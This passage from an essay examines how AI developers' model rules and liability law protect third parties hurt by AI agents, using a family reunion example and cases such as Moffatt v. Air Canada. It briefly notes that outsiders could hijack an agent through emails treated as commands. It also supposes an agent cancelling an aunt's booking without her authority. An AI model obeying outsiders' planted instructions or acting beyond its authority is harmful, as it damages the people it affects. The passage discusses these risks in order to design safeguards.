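A developer can also protect third parties through the rules it trains its models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else, whose interests Claude should still care about. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. It should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and when it weighs a possible harm, it should consider whether the harm would fall only on people who have consented.

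The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec protects non-users mainly through limits on causing harm and revealing private information. It also tells agents to control side effects and stay within an agreed scope, but that scope is agreed with the user or the developer who built the application. The nephew could accept what happens to his aunt's deposit as a side effect. Anthropic's document addresses people like her more directly, though it leaves a lot to Claude's judgment. Neither document requires an agent to get a third party's consent before affecting them.

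Both also treat what outsiders write as information, not as instructions. Otherwise, a stranger could take control of an agent by sending it an email. But the same rule applies to refusals. If the aunt writes "Do not cancel my booking", the agent should consider her message but need not obey it as it would an instruction from her nephew. Developers could make an exception for refusals about something that belongs to the sender. A false refusal would usually do less damage than a false command because it could only stop the agent from acting, although a rival could still use one to obstruct a legitimate task.

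These documents guide training and give third parties no rights they could enforce in court. A model may also fail to follow them. If Claude or ChatGPT ignored the aunt's refusal, she would have to base any legal complaint on an existing law instead.

### Paying afterwards

The usual alternative to prior consent is to let agents act and make somebody pay for the damage. This has the practical advantage that nobody has to identify every affected person in advance, and those people cannot veto the action. Liability also gives providers and users a reason to prevent mistakes that no consent form would have mentioned.

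An AI agent cannot pay damages. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that European law treats an agent as a means of expressing somebody's will, so claims have to be against people or companies. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

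The law of agency could help the aunt even without a claim for money. Rida notes that an act beyond a representative's authority generally does not bind the person represented. The nephew had no authority to cancel in his aunt's name, so she could argue that her booking still stands. The main exception is apparent authority, which would apply if the hall reasonably believed that he had her permission, perhaps because he had the confirmation number. A new EU digital identity system could reduce such mistakes by letting a person issue an electronic statement, such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", that a business can check. If the hall asked for one before accepting a cancellation, it would in effect be asking for the aunt's consent.

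Other losses fit liability law less well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. The grandfather might have a claim if his fright caused a medically recognised psychological injury. The directive would not let the aunt recover her deposit or let the cousin claim because the agent had read about her illness. The cousin might do better under the GDPR. The EU's highest court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a person must prove that a breach caused her damage, but that distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

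Small losses are a problem for any system that relies on victims to claim. Suppose each of an agent's mistakes costs someone £100, and only one victim in 20 finds out and claims. The provider then pays an average of £5 per mistake and has little reason to spend more than that on preventing one. For the provider to bear the full cost, damages must be *L*/*p*, where *L* is each victim's loss and *p* is the share of victims who claim. In this example, damages would have to be £2,000 per claim.

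Fixed damages, like those in the American phone and recording laws, are a rough way to achieve this. They let people sue without proving a loss and make it worthwhile for lawyers to bring many small claims together. They can also be far out of proportion to the harm. If the reunion agent phoned all 40 guests on their mobiles in a synthetic voice without their consent, the nephew could owe $20,000 for calls about moving a party. It would be fairer to make the provider pay, since it decides how its agents make calls and can spread the cost over all its customers.

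Higher damages would also affect how often agents ask for consent. A provider that expected to pay £2,000 for every wrongful cancellation for which it was liable would probably have its agent email the aunt first.
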